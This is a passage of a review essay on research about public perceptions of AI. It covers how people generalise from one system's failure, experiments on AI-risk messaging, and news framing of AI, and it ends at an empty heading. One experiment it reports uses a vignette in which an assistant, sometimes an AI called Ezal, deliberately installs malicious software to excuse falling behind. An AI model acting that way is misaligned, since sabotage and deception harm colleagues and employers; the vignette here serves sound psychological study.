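### From taxes and aliens to AI

Many people have had decades to form views on tax, and their party tells them what to think. Far fewer had firm views on AI before 2022, so changing one opinion about AI may still easily change related ones, as it did with the unfamiliar aliens. This effect could weaken if AI becomes more partisan.

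Whether changing one opinion changes another probably also depends on how similar the two are. Two chatbots are about as similar as two products in a shop, so a bad experience with one could easily put people off the other. The claims "Chatbots make mistakes" and "AI could cause human extinction" are much less alike. They are more like the pairs of topics in Coppock and Green's experiments, which people could have connected through a general principle but mostly didn't.

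The political experiments also don't test one of the best reasons for doubt to spread, which is that a source has lost credibility, like the blogger with the false customer figure. Coppock and Green gave people arguments about policies but never revealed that an author had lied. People who ignore the logical connections between taxes and railways could still quickly stop believing an author who lied.

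Most of these experiments gave people a single message, while someone interested in AI may read hundreds of articles a year. A spillover too small to detect after one article might add up over hundreds.

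## How people generalise from one AI system's failure

People who read that one government's algorithm has failed tend to expect another government's algorithm to fail too. They generalise less from one official's incompetence to officials in other states. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) gives this difference its name and reports it repeatedly in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

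### Michigan's mistakes and Arkansas's algorithm

In one of these studies, 502 Americans read that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. They were then randomly assigned to read that either an algorithm or a person had done these calculations for Michigan and got most of them wrong. Those who read about the algorithm rated how likely an algorithm in Arkansas was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), and the others rated a person in Arkansas. The average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

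Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. Psychologists have long found that people see more variety within their own group than in other groups, and algorithms are far outside that group. The same 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing this work across the country were to each other, averaging 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the gap in expected failure shrank from 0.67 points to 0.19, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the ratings and predictions are only correlated. Someone who has just predicted that Arkansas's algorithm will fail may call the algorithms similar to justify the prediction.

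Another study tested the explanation more directly by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The studies had no comparison group that read about no failure, so the higher ratings for algorithms might only show that people distrust algorithms in general. If so, the information about contractors should have made little difference, but it removed most of the gap between algorithms and people. The message was heavy-handed, however, and some participants may just have given the answer it suggested.

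Human oversight also removed the difference. The average rating was 4.30 when an official in the second state would use the algorithm's calculation but make the final decision, compared with 5.39 when an algorithm would decide alone. But participants may still have expected the algorithm to fail and trusted the official to catch its mistakes.

People who felt uncomfortable with new technology generalised more. Expertise seems to make little difference, since 202 people with a background in computing or high technology generalised about as much as everyone else.

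Blame spread less easily between companies than between algorithms. In a further study of 299 people, the rating was 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand. A scandal at one AI company might therefore damage the reputation of AI more than that of technology companies, at least if people blame the software and not the managers.

These expectations could affect what people do. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 parents and expectant parents whether they would apply for a family benefit if they needed it. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were about one point less willing on a seven-point scale than those who had read about a person's failure. But the expectation of errors accounted for only about 30% of this gap. Perhaps many parents didn't want a machine to decide whether their family got help.

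Generalising from one algorithm to another is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues consider it hard to justify for government systems, which different contractors or agencies build separately. But many AI products now run on models from the same few companies. If a hospital's chatbot and a bank's chatbot use the same model, a fault in one is a good reason to check the other.

### A saboteur called Ezal

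Bad behaviour by one AI system can worsen people's opinions of other systems. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments about an office assistant who deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupts everyone's work and gets many colleagues into trouble. In the comparison version, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong.

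In the first experiment, 720 participants read about either a chatbot or a human assistant, then rated that assistant and that kind of assistant in general. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal, a name the researchers chose because it sounded neither very human nor very machine-like. These participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general.

The table shows how much the sabotage raised immorality ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column is the change for the group divided by the change for the assistant.

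| Assistant | Change for the assistant | Group | Change for the group | Group change as a share of assistant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Unnamed human | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first experiment, the sabotage explained about 13% of the variation in ratings of the groups, after setting aside differences between chatbots and humans (a partial eta squared of 0.13). The effect on ratings of chatbot assistants as a group was not significantly larger than the effect on ratings of human assistants. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally generalise more from AI than from humans, although the experiment tested sabotage, not incompetence.

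The second experiment did find a difference between AIs and humans. One AI's sabotage made people think worse of all AIs, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, while one human's sabotage had no clear effect on opinions of humanity. The difference was fairly small (partial eta squared = 0.04). Between the experiments, the researchers named the assistant, widened the groups and began asking everyone about both groups, so it is unclear which change stopped people from generalising from one human to humanity.

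"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. Participants' opinion of AIs was easier to change, but they still thought better of AIs than of humans. Those who read about Ezal the AI rated AIs in general at 3.61 for immorality, while those who read about Ezal the human rated humans at 4.15.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group and that they have too little experience of AIs to have settled opinions. They didn't test either idea. Inexperience could produce the result by itself. Suppose someone knows three AI systems, all well behaved, and then reads about a fourth that sabotages an office. The share of bad AIs they know of rises from 0% to 25%. If they also know 1,000 people, 100 of them dishonest, learning of one more dishonest person raises the share of dishonest people only from 10% to about 10.1%. If inexperience is the cause, the effect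 should weaken as people get to know more AI systems.

### Why a miscounted letter does so much damage

ChatGPT once became notorious for failing to count the letter r in "strawberry". Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so counting letters is awkward for them in a way that it isn't for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people nevertheless judge AI much as they would judge another person. They treat performance in a subject as the result of a single underlying ability, and they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. The researchers call this "human projection" and write it as:

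perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

λ ranges from 0, for someone who knows which tasks are hard for AI, to 1, for someone who judges this entirely by which tasks are hard for people.

Suppose a user thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. The user assumes that a strong system fails 1% of easy tasks and succeeds at 60% of hard ones, while a weak system fails 20% of easy tasks and succeeds at 20% of hard ones. The user would then give the system a 40% chance of answering a difficult legal question correctly.

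If the system then fails another hard task, the probability that it is weak rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, and the user's estimate for the legal question falls to 0.33. But if it miscounts the letters in a word, the probability that it is weak rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) = 0.95, and the estimate falls to 0.22.

The user's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a strong system rarely miscounts letters. If strong and weak systems miscount equally often, the error is no reason to change the estimate of how strong the system is.

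To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they tested solved 82% of them, and it was no more likely to fail the ones people found hard. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. The researchers then showed each participant how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked about a different one. They estimated that failure on an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 percentage points more than failure on a hard one, and that success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than success on an easy one.

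Projection can make people too impressed with AI as well as too dismissive of it. Raux told Zaino in *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms* that people overreact to both surprising successes and surprising failures. For example, someone who sees an AI pass a law exam may trust it too much with a shopping list.

The researchers also tried this with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers and then two useless ones. For some participants, the useless answers were close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. For others, they were absurd, such as a baby food recommendation in reply to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

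Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the absurd answers. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use Dewey, too few to support a firm conclusion. Dreyfuss and Raux think people overreacted, because Dewey was usually accurate. People may also lose more trust over the errors that do less harm, since absurd answers are easier to spot and parents are more likely to follow a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

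Making AI seem less human may reduce projection. In another experiment, 117 people assigned maths problems to either a human or an AI. Humans were better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones, so the best choice was to split the work. When the AI had the name Morgan and a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers called it a "black box".

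### How far the damage reaches

All the problems in these experiments came from mathematics, so the results don't show that a miscounted letter lowers people's opinion of an AI's legal advice. Findings from other research differ on how far people generalise. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This suggests that one failure could lower people's confidence in an AI on almost any task.

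Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that people generalised much less. They showed people how a language model had answered one question, then asked whether this changed their expectations about another. For most randomly chosen pairs, it didn't. In their example, people might infer from a model's good answers in college physics that it can do elementary mathematics, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. They then collected almost 19,000 examples from 79 kinds of task, favouring pairs that were likely to change people's expectations.

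The two findings may be compatible. People may think of AI as generally good or bad, yet change that view little after seeing it answer one exam question. A mistake that makes headlines because a child could have avoided it may change their view more. Dreyfuss and Raux's model would predict this, but their experiments covered only mathematics and parenting advice.

### Newer tests of silly mistakes

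The most direct recent test casts some doubt on the idea that failures on easy tasks matter more than failures on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed one, three or five of them, and the failures were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly.

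The average bid fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error mattered less. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. But the experiment can't rule out that easy failures lowered bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two extra errors did.

Easy failures lowered participants' agreement with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" slightly more than hard failures did. These statements concern AI in general, so one tool's easy failures may have slightly worsened participants' views of AI beyond that tool. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy failures also lowered bids more than five hard ones, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

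The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because of how much participants saw. Anthis and colleagues showed them ten attempts and a summary, enough for them to notice which diagrams the tool got wrong. Someone who sees only one screenshot of a chatbot's mistake about strawberries has to guess what else it gets wrong.

People seem to judge an AI system more harshly when its mistake is implausible than when it is plausible. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated software that detects people in images. For images of two to four people, the average rating was about 94 when the software found everyone, 73 when it made a plausible miss and 51 when it made an implausible one. The experiment did not test whether one system's mistakes affected ratings of other systems.

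Projection may also be hard to unlearn. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people overestimated how closely an AI's choices about matters such as risk and sharing money would resemble their own. Those with more experience of AI did not do this significantly less. These results are compatible with Longoni and colleagues' argument that people treat AI as an outsider, because people can believe that all members of an outside group are alike and still expect that group to behave as they would.

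### Why AI failures spread and political opinions don't

In the two sabotage experiments, opinions of AIs as a group changed 39% and 63% as much as opinions of the AI at fault. In Coppock and Green's experiments with newspaper articles, the average spillover from one policy to another was about zero. The difference probably has several causes.

People may generalise from one AI system's failure to another because the systems share a label. Participants read that "an algorithm" had failed in Michigan, then answered a question about "an algorithm" doing the same job in Arkansas. Someone who had read about transport subsidies would have had to work out that the argument also applied to veterans' health care. The study that mentioned different contractors supports this explanation, because participants generalised much less from the failure when they had a reason to think the label meant little.

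The questions also measured different things. Participants had to predict whether Arkansas's algorithm would make mistakes, and Michigan's failure was almost the only evidence they had, since few people know anything about benefits software in Arkansas. Whether veterans should have private insurance is a question about what the government ought to do, and people can have many reasons for their answer that an article about railways wouldn't affect.

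The AI experiments don't meet Coppock and Green's standard for showing that one opinion changes another. A story about a dishonest AI is direct evidence about what AIs are like, so it could change people's opinions of Ezal and of AIs in general separately. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. A better comparison would give the same people a story about a failed algorithm, then ask them both whether other algorithms will fail and whether the government should regulate AI. If the label and the kind of question explain why the results differ, the story should affect the first answer much more than the second.

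### From "AI fails at this" to "AI is not dangerous"

Participants in these experiments generalised from one system to another, or from one task to another. None of the experiments tested whether ordinary people also generalise from performance to danger, for example by concluding that AI could never escape human control because it miscounted the letters in a word. Critics who cite AI's errors against warnings of extinction often reason this way.

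Failure made people more wary in the experiments that come closest to measuring danger. Longoni and colleagues told 200 people that a police system for preventing child abuse had failed. Participants then rated their trust in a different police department that used either an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. Ezal's sabotage also made people expect worse behaviour from AIs.

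A silly mistake could still reduce fear of a takeover indirectly, by making AI seem less capable. For the same reason, it could increase fear that people will rely on AI too much, as disappointing products did for the reader in the earlier example.

Researchers could test whether people generalise from one AI system's failure by showing a random half of participants an example of a system miscounting a letter in a word. They would then ask all participants how capable they expect AI to become, how likely they think it is to escape human control, and how likely they think it is to harm patients through errors.

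## Experiments on messages about AI risk

In research from 2024, people who read that AI could wipe out humanity then took that danger somewhat more seriously, and took the harm AI already does about as seriously as before. This contradicts a popular argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Other experiments have tested which messages people find most compelling, and whether persuasive messages also get people to act. The most direct test of whether doubt spreads would be to debunk one claim about AI and then measure belief in another, but nobody seems to have done this.

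### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes at the start of a reply. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that fears for human survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although its committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

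Researchers can test the distraction argument's prediction that hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. One group saw five about existential threats, another saw five about present harms, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none.

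Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
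| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have looked statistically significant even if all of them were false. After they corrected for this, only three effects in the table were still significant. Two were the increases of 0.28 and 0.25 for existential risks. The third was the increase of 0.18 for present harms, where the distraction argument predicts a decrease.

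The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the argument, and it only just missed significance after the correction. But Study 3 found a small rise. Judging by its p-value, Study 3's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Study 2 therefore probably overestimated the fall, unless Britons react differently from Americans.

Worry about extinction may even have spread to present harms. On the five-point scale, ratings for present harms rose about two-thirds as much as ratings for existential risks in Study 1, and about half as much in Study 3. However, the headlines could have changed both ratings directly, as the story about Ezal the saboteur could have. The control group also read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading five gloomy headlines about AI, whatever their subject.

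In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks". The ratings don't quite show this, because participants rated likelihood and impact, not worry. They thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange because existential harm would mean the end of humanity.

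### What the experiments leave open

Five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and the distraction argument is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 offers some support for that argument, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The organisers replied that existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with present harms.

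Arvind Narayanan, one of the AI critics mentioned earlier, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before. He no longer believed the version about institutions either. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts. Swoboda and colleagues add that AI companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies only want to talk about the distant future.

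Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether disbelieving one claim about AI risk makes people doubt others. Participants read headlines that presented each danger as news, and weren't told that any were false. Some probably disbelieved the extinction headlines. If this had led many of them to dismiss bias and misinformation too, average ratings of present harms should have fallen, but they mostly didn't. However, other participants could have become more concerned about present harms, offsetting the drop.

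### When one worry affects other beliefs

An experiment about AI and the environment comes closer to testing whether scepticism about one claim spreads to others. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned each of 2,142 Americans to receive a text about how AI saves energy, a text comparing AI's energy use with that of whole countries, or no text. Participants then rated AI's impact on several things from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

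The negative text lowered ratings of AI's impact on the environment by 29 points and on humanity by 10.5 points. The drop for humanity was 36% as large as the drop for the environment, close to the 39% for Ezal. The positive text raised ratings for the environment by 20.5 points but had no significant effect on ratings for humanity.

Bad news about AI may therefore spread more easily than good news. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings, while their negative text was about AI more generally. The difference between the two effects on ratings for humanity could also be due to chance, judging by the published p-values.

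It's also reasonable to think worse of AI's impact on humanity after learning that it harms the environment, because people live in the environment. A stricter test would have included a question about something unrelated to energy, such as whether AI makes biased decisions. One sign that people lump different kinds of AI together was that the text about energy-efficient buildings made them more willing to pay for a chatbot.

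Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Text from an AI company might have had a different effect, since many people already distrust such companies.

Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to affect every belief about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if those views had not changed as if they had.

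The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although this was one of the beliefs closest to the articles' subject. The group was small, and the researchers asked different questions about control before and after participants read the articles. They also compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the changes could come from taking a second survey.

Hou and colleagues' main experiment tested the effect of wording on 718 other participants. Some read that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The human-like language had little or no effect on what people believed about AI. Reading such language once seems to matter much less than the claims in the text, although critics often blame it for hype.

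Negative news may also change how people weigh risks against benefits. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly assigned 1,150 people in Germany to read a positive or negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles dealt with workers' autonomy, job security or safety. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots in general, and the framing affected all three ratings.

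Among people who had read a positive article, perceived benefits raised the robots' overall value by about the same amount regardless of how risky the robots seemed. Among those who had read a negative article, benefits counted for less when people saw more risk. In this second group, the weight on benefits was 0.63 for someone with an average view of the risk, and about 0.31 for someone whose perception of risk was one standard deviation higher.

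This pattern was statistically significant after negative articles but not after positive ones, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison of the two effects. The main analysis also combines the three subjects, so it can't show whether an article about accidents made people worry more about jobs.

### Which messages people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

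Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The choice of messages affected these results. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A differently worded extinction warning might also have scored better.

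The method also makes people choose between messages, so the ones about extinction could rank last even if all 18 made someone want to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether any message changed what people believed. Their result is therefore better evidence of people's priorities than of their doubts, as is Jain's poll, in which most people who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two issues.

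The Centre for Future Generations, which works on policy, produced *From catastrophic to concrete* with the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the communications agency Blue State. The paper treats extinction as a serious danger, so the three organisations had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they were already arguing for messages about everyday harms, and they present the test as confirming that approach.

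One plan is to use concern about jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI's risks more broadly. This may not work if people judge each risk separately. Parents who want safer chatbots for their children might be satisfied with an age limit and have no interest in rules for superintelligence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the claims in one story. Engagious, a consultancy, held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which liberals and conservatives turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. The story that worked with both groups began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the break-in at Hugging Face and ended with future catastrophes. The tests did not use random assignment, so they can't establish whether the early parts made the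 catastrophes more believable or just kept people listening.

### Persuasion and action

A message can change people's opinions without getting them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while others read nothing. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

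Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but only two of their three statements had this effect.

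Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but about 3% did. This may be partly because participants got the link only at the end of the survey. Still, the gap is a good reason to be careful with Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, which depends on people knowing what would make them act.

The change in opinion didn't last. About two months later, 2,991 participants answered more questions, and they were equally likely to want intervention whichever statements they had read. The statements had also made no significant difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. Someone persuaded that AI threatens jobs in general may still not believe it threatens their own.

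Telling people that the danger is close may not make them more alarmed. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. Trippenbach and colleagues think that messages about jobs work because the danger feels close and personal. If they are right, being able to picture losing a job may matter more than expecting to lose it soon.

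### A book talk at Harvard

An hour of argument might be more persuasive than a short text. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

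The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people at the event, 89 answered both before and after it. Among those 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

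People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

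The newcomers may have changed most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were more willing to defer to the speaker. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

This audience was very unusual. Even before the talk, its median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. There was no control group, so it's hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people. About half the audience is missing from the results, and people who weren't convinced may have been less likely to answer the second survey. Kestin and Soares asked only about extinction, so their results can't show whether people who became more worried about it also changed their minds about jobs or bias.

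### The missing experiment

All these experiments gave people reasons to believe something good or bad about AI. To find out whether scepticism spreads, researchers would have to give people a good reason to stop believing a claim, then ask about other claims.

*Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, a registered trial with a planned sample of 1,400 Americans, could come close to testing whether doubt about one AI claim spreads to others. One group learns how much energy different AI tasks use, and the trial measures attitudes to AI afterwards. For participants who had overestimated the energy use, this information would debunk a claim about AI. But the researchers would also have to ask about claims unrelated to energy to see whether the doubt spreads.

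A more direct test could use a claim that a chatbot diagnoses rare diseases better than specialists do. Half the participants would read that the company behind the chatbot had made the claim, and the other half that an unconnected blogger had made it. Within each half, a random half would then learn that an independent test had proved the claim false. Everyone would rate how likely they thought four other claims were:

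- The company's chatbot keeps patients' data private, as the company says.
- AI could escape human control.
- Criminals use AI to imitate people's voices.
- Patients will come to harm if hospitals rely on chatbots.

If people reasoned well, the debunking should make them doubt the privacy claim more when the company had made the false claim than when the blogger had. It should also make harm to patients seem more likely, but it should hardly affect belief that criminals imitate voices. If that belief fell sharply, doubt would have spread without a good reason.

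The claim about human control is harder to judge, because a failure at diagnosis is some evidence about what AI will be able to do later. Before the debunking, researchers could ask participants how likely AI would be to escape control if it became very capable, and how likely if it didn't. They would also ask, before and after the debunking, how likely AI is to become very capable. Researchers could then use the law of total probability to calculate how much each person's fear should change given their own beliefs, and compare that with the actual change.

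Such an experiment would need to be large. If the debunking changed belief in the original claim by 0.4 standard deviations, and belief in another claim by a quarter as much, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that across their three experiments. A second survey two months later would show whether the doubt lasted longer than the opinions did in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

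## How news coverage groups claims about AI

Most news stories about AI report no harm from it, and those that do are more often about jobs, misuse or bias than about extinction. Researchers have usually counted each type of claim about harm separately, and know much less about which types journalists combine in a story.

### Media packages

The standard account of how the press groups claims comes from a 1989 study of nuclear power coverage by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They identified a handful of "media packages" in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s. Each package has a central idea about what the issue is, and metaphors, catchphrases, images and arguments that convey it.

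In the "progress" package, nuclear power was about society's commitment to technology and economic growth. This was the usual view in the 1950s, when a Disney children's book called the atom "our friend". In the "runaway" package, nuclear power was something people had built but could no longer control. In the "public accountability" package, companies that put profit before safety were to blame. In the "devil's bargain" package, nuclear power had real benefits but would eventually lead to terrible harm.

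People use a package to interpret new events. Someone who thinks in terms of progress may see a reactor accident as a fault that engineers will fix, while someone who thinks in terms of runaway technology may see it as proof that nobody is in charge. News coverage tends to leave out facts that don't fit. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, few news reports after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster mentioned the safety record of American plants for comparison, so the prevailing frames went unchallenged.

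A news story can bring a package of claims to mind without spelling them all out. Van Gorp (2007) argues in *The Constructionist Approach to Framing* that some words and images are so powerful that a single mention is enough for readers to fill in the causes and consequences themselves. A picture of Frankenstein's monster above an article about chatbots could therefore suggest claims that the article never makes.

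In 2024, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives about AI: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The first two support opposite policies, but both assume that AI will become enormously powerful. None of the four covers the view that AI is overhyped and will change little. A journalist who sorted every opinion into these narratives might put that view under immediate risks, because critics of hype often worry about present harms too. This would combine doubt about what AI can do with a belief about the harm it does.

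### Finding frames in text

In the oldest method, people read articles and label them. A careful reader can recognise sarcasm, or notice that a journalist quoted a warning only to rebut it. But reading is slow, and Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that several of the closest readings of AI news covered only 40 to 136 articles, too few to say much about the press in general.

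Topic models can search hundreds of thousands of articles for groups of words that tend to occur in similar contexts. Researchers then name each group. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis and colleagues found a group in tweets that they named "existential risk". Its closest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The model can show that people use these words in similar ways, but not whether they were frightened, hopeful or joking. Many topics are also subjects rather than frames. A story about AI in healthcare, for example, could blame a doctor, a hospital or a software company, and each of these is a different frame.

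A third method is to have a language model classify the text. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to summarise every harm mentioned in each article and assign it to one of seven categories. They checked the model's categories against 300 harms they had classified by hand. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90 out of 1, but 0.76 for the hardest category.

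This method is accurate, but it records the harms in each article separately. If a columnist argues that talk of extinction is marketing because chatbots make things up, a list of separate harms will leave out that reasoning. The 12,385 articles in the study contained 36,793 harms, about three per article, so the same data could show which harms journalists mention together, but Allaham and colleagues report each category separately.

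Ryazanov and colleagues tried to keep more of the meaning. Their software looks in each sentence for a situation and the people and things involved in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, it records a warning with artists as the speakers. This shows who is warning about what, but only if one sentence contains all of that information and mentions AI by name.

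### Which harms the news reports

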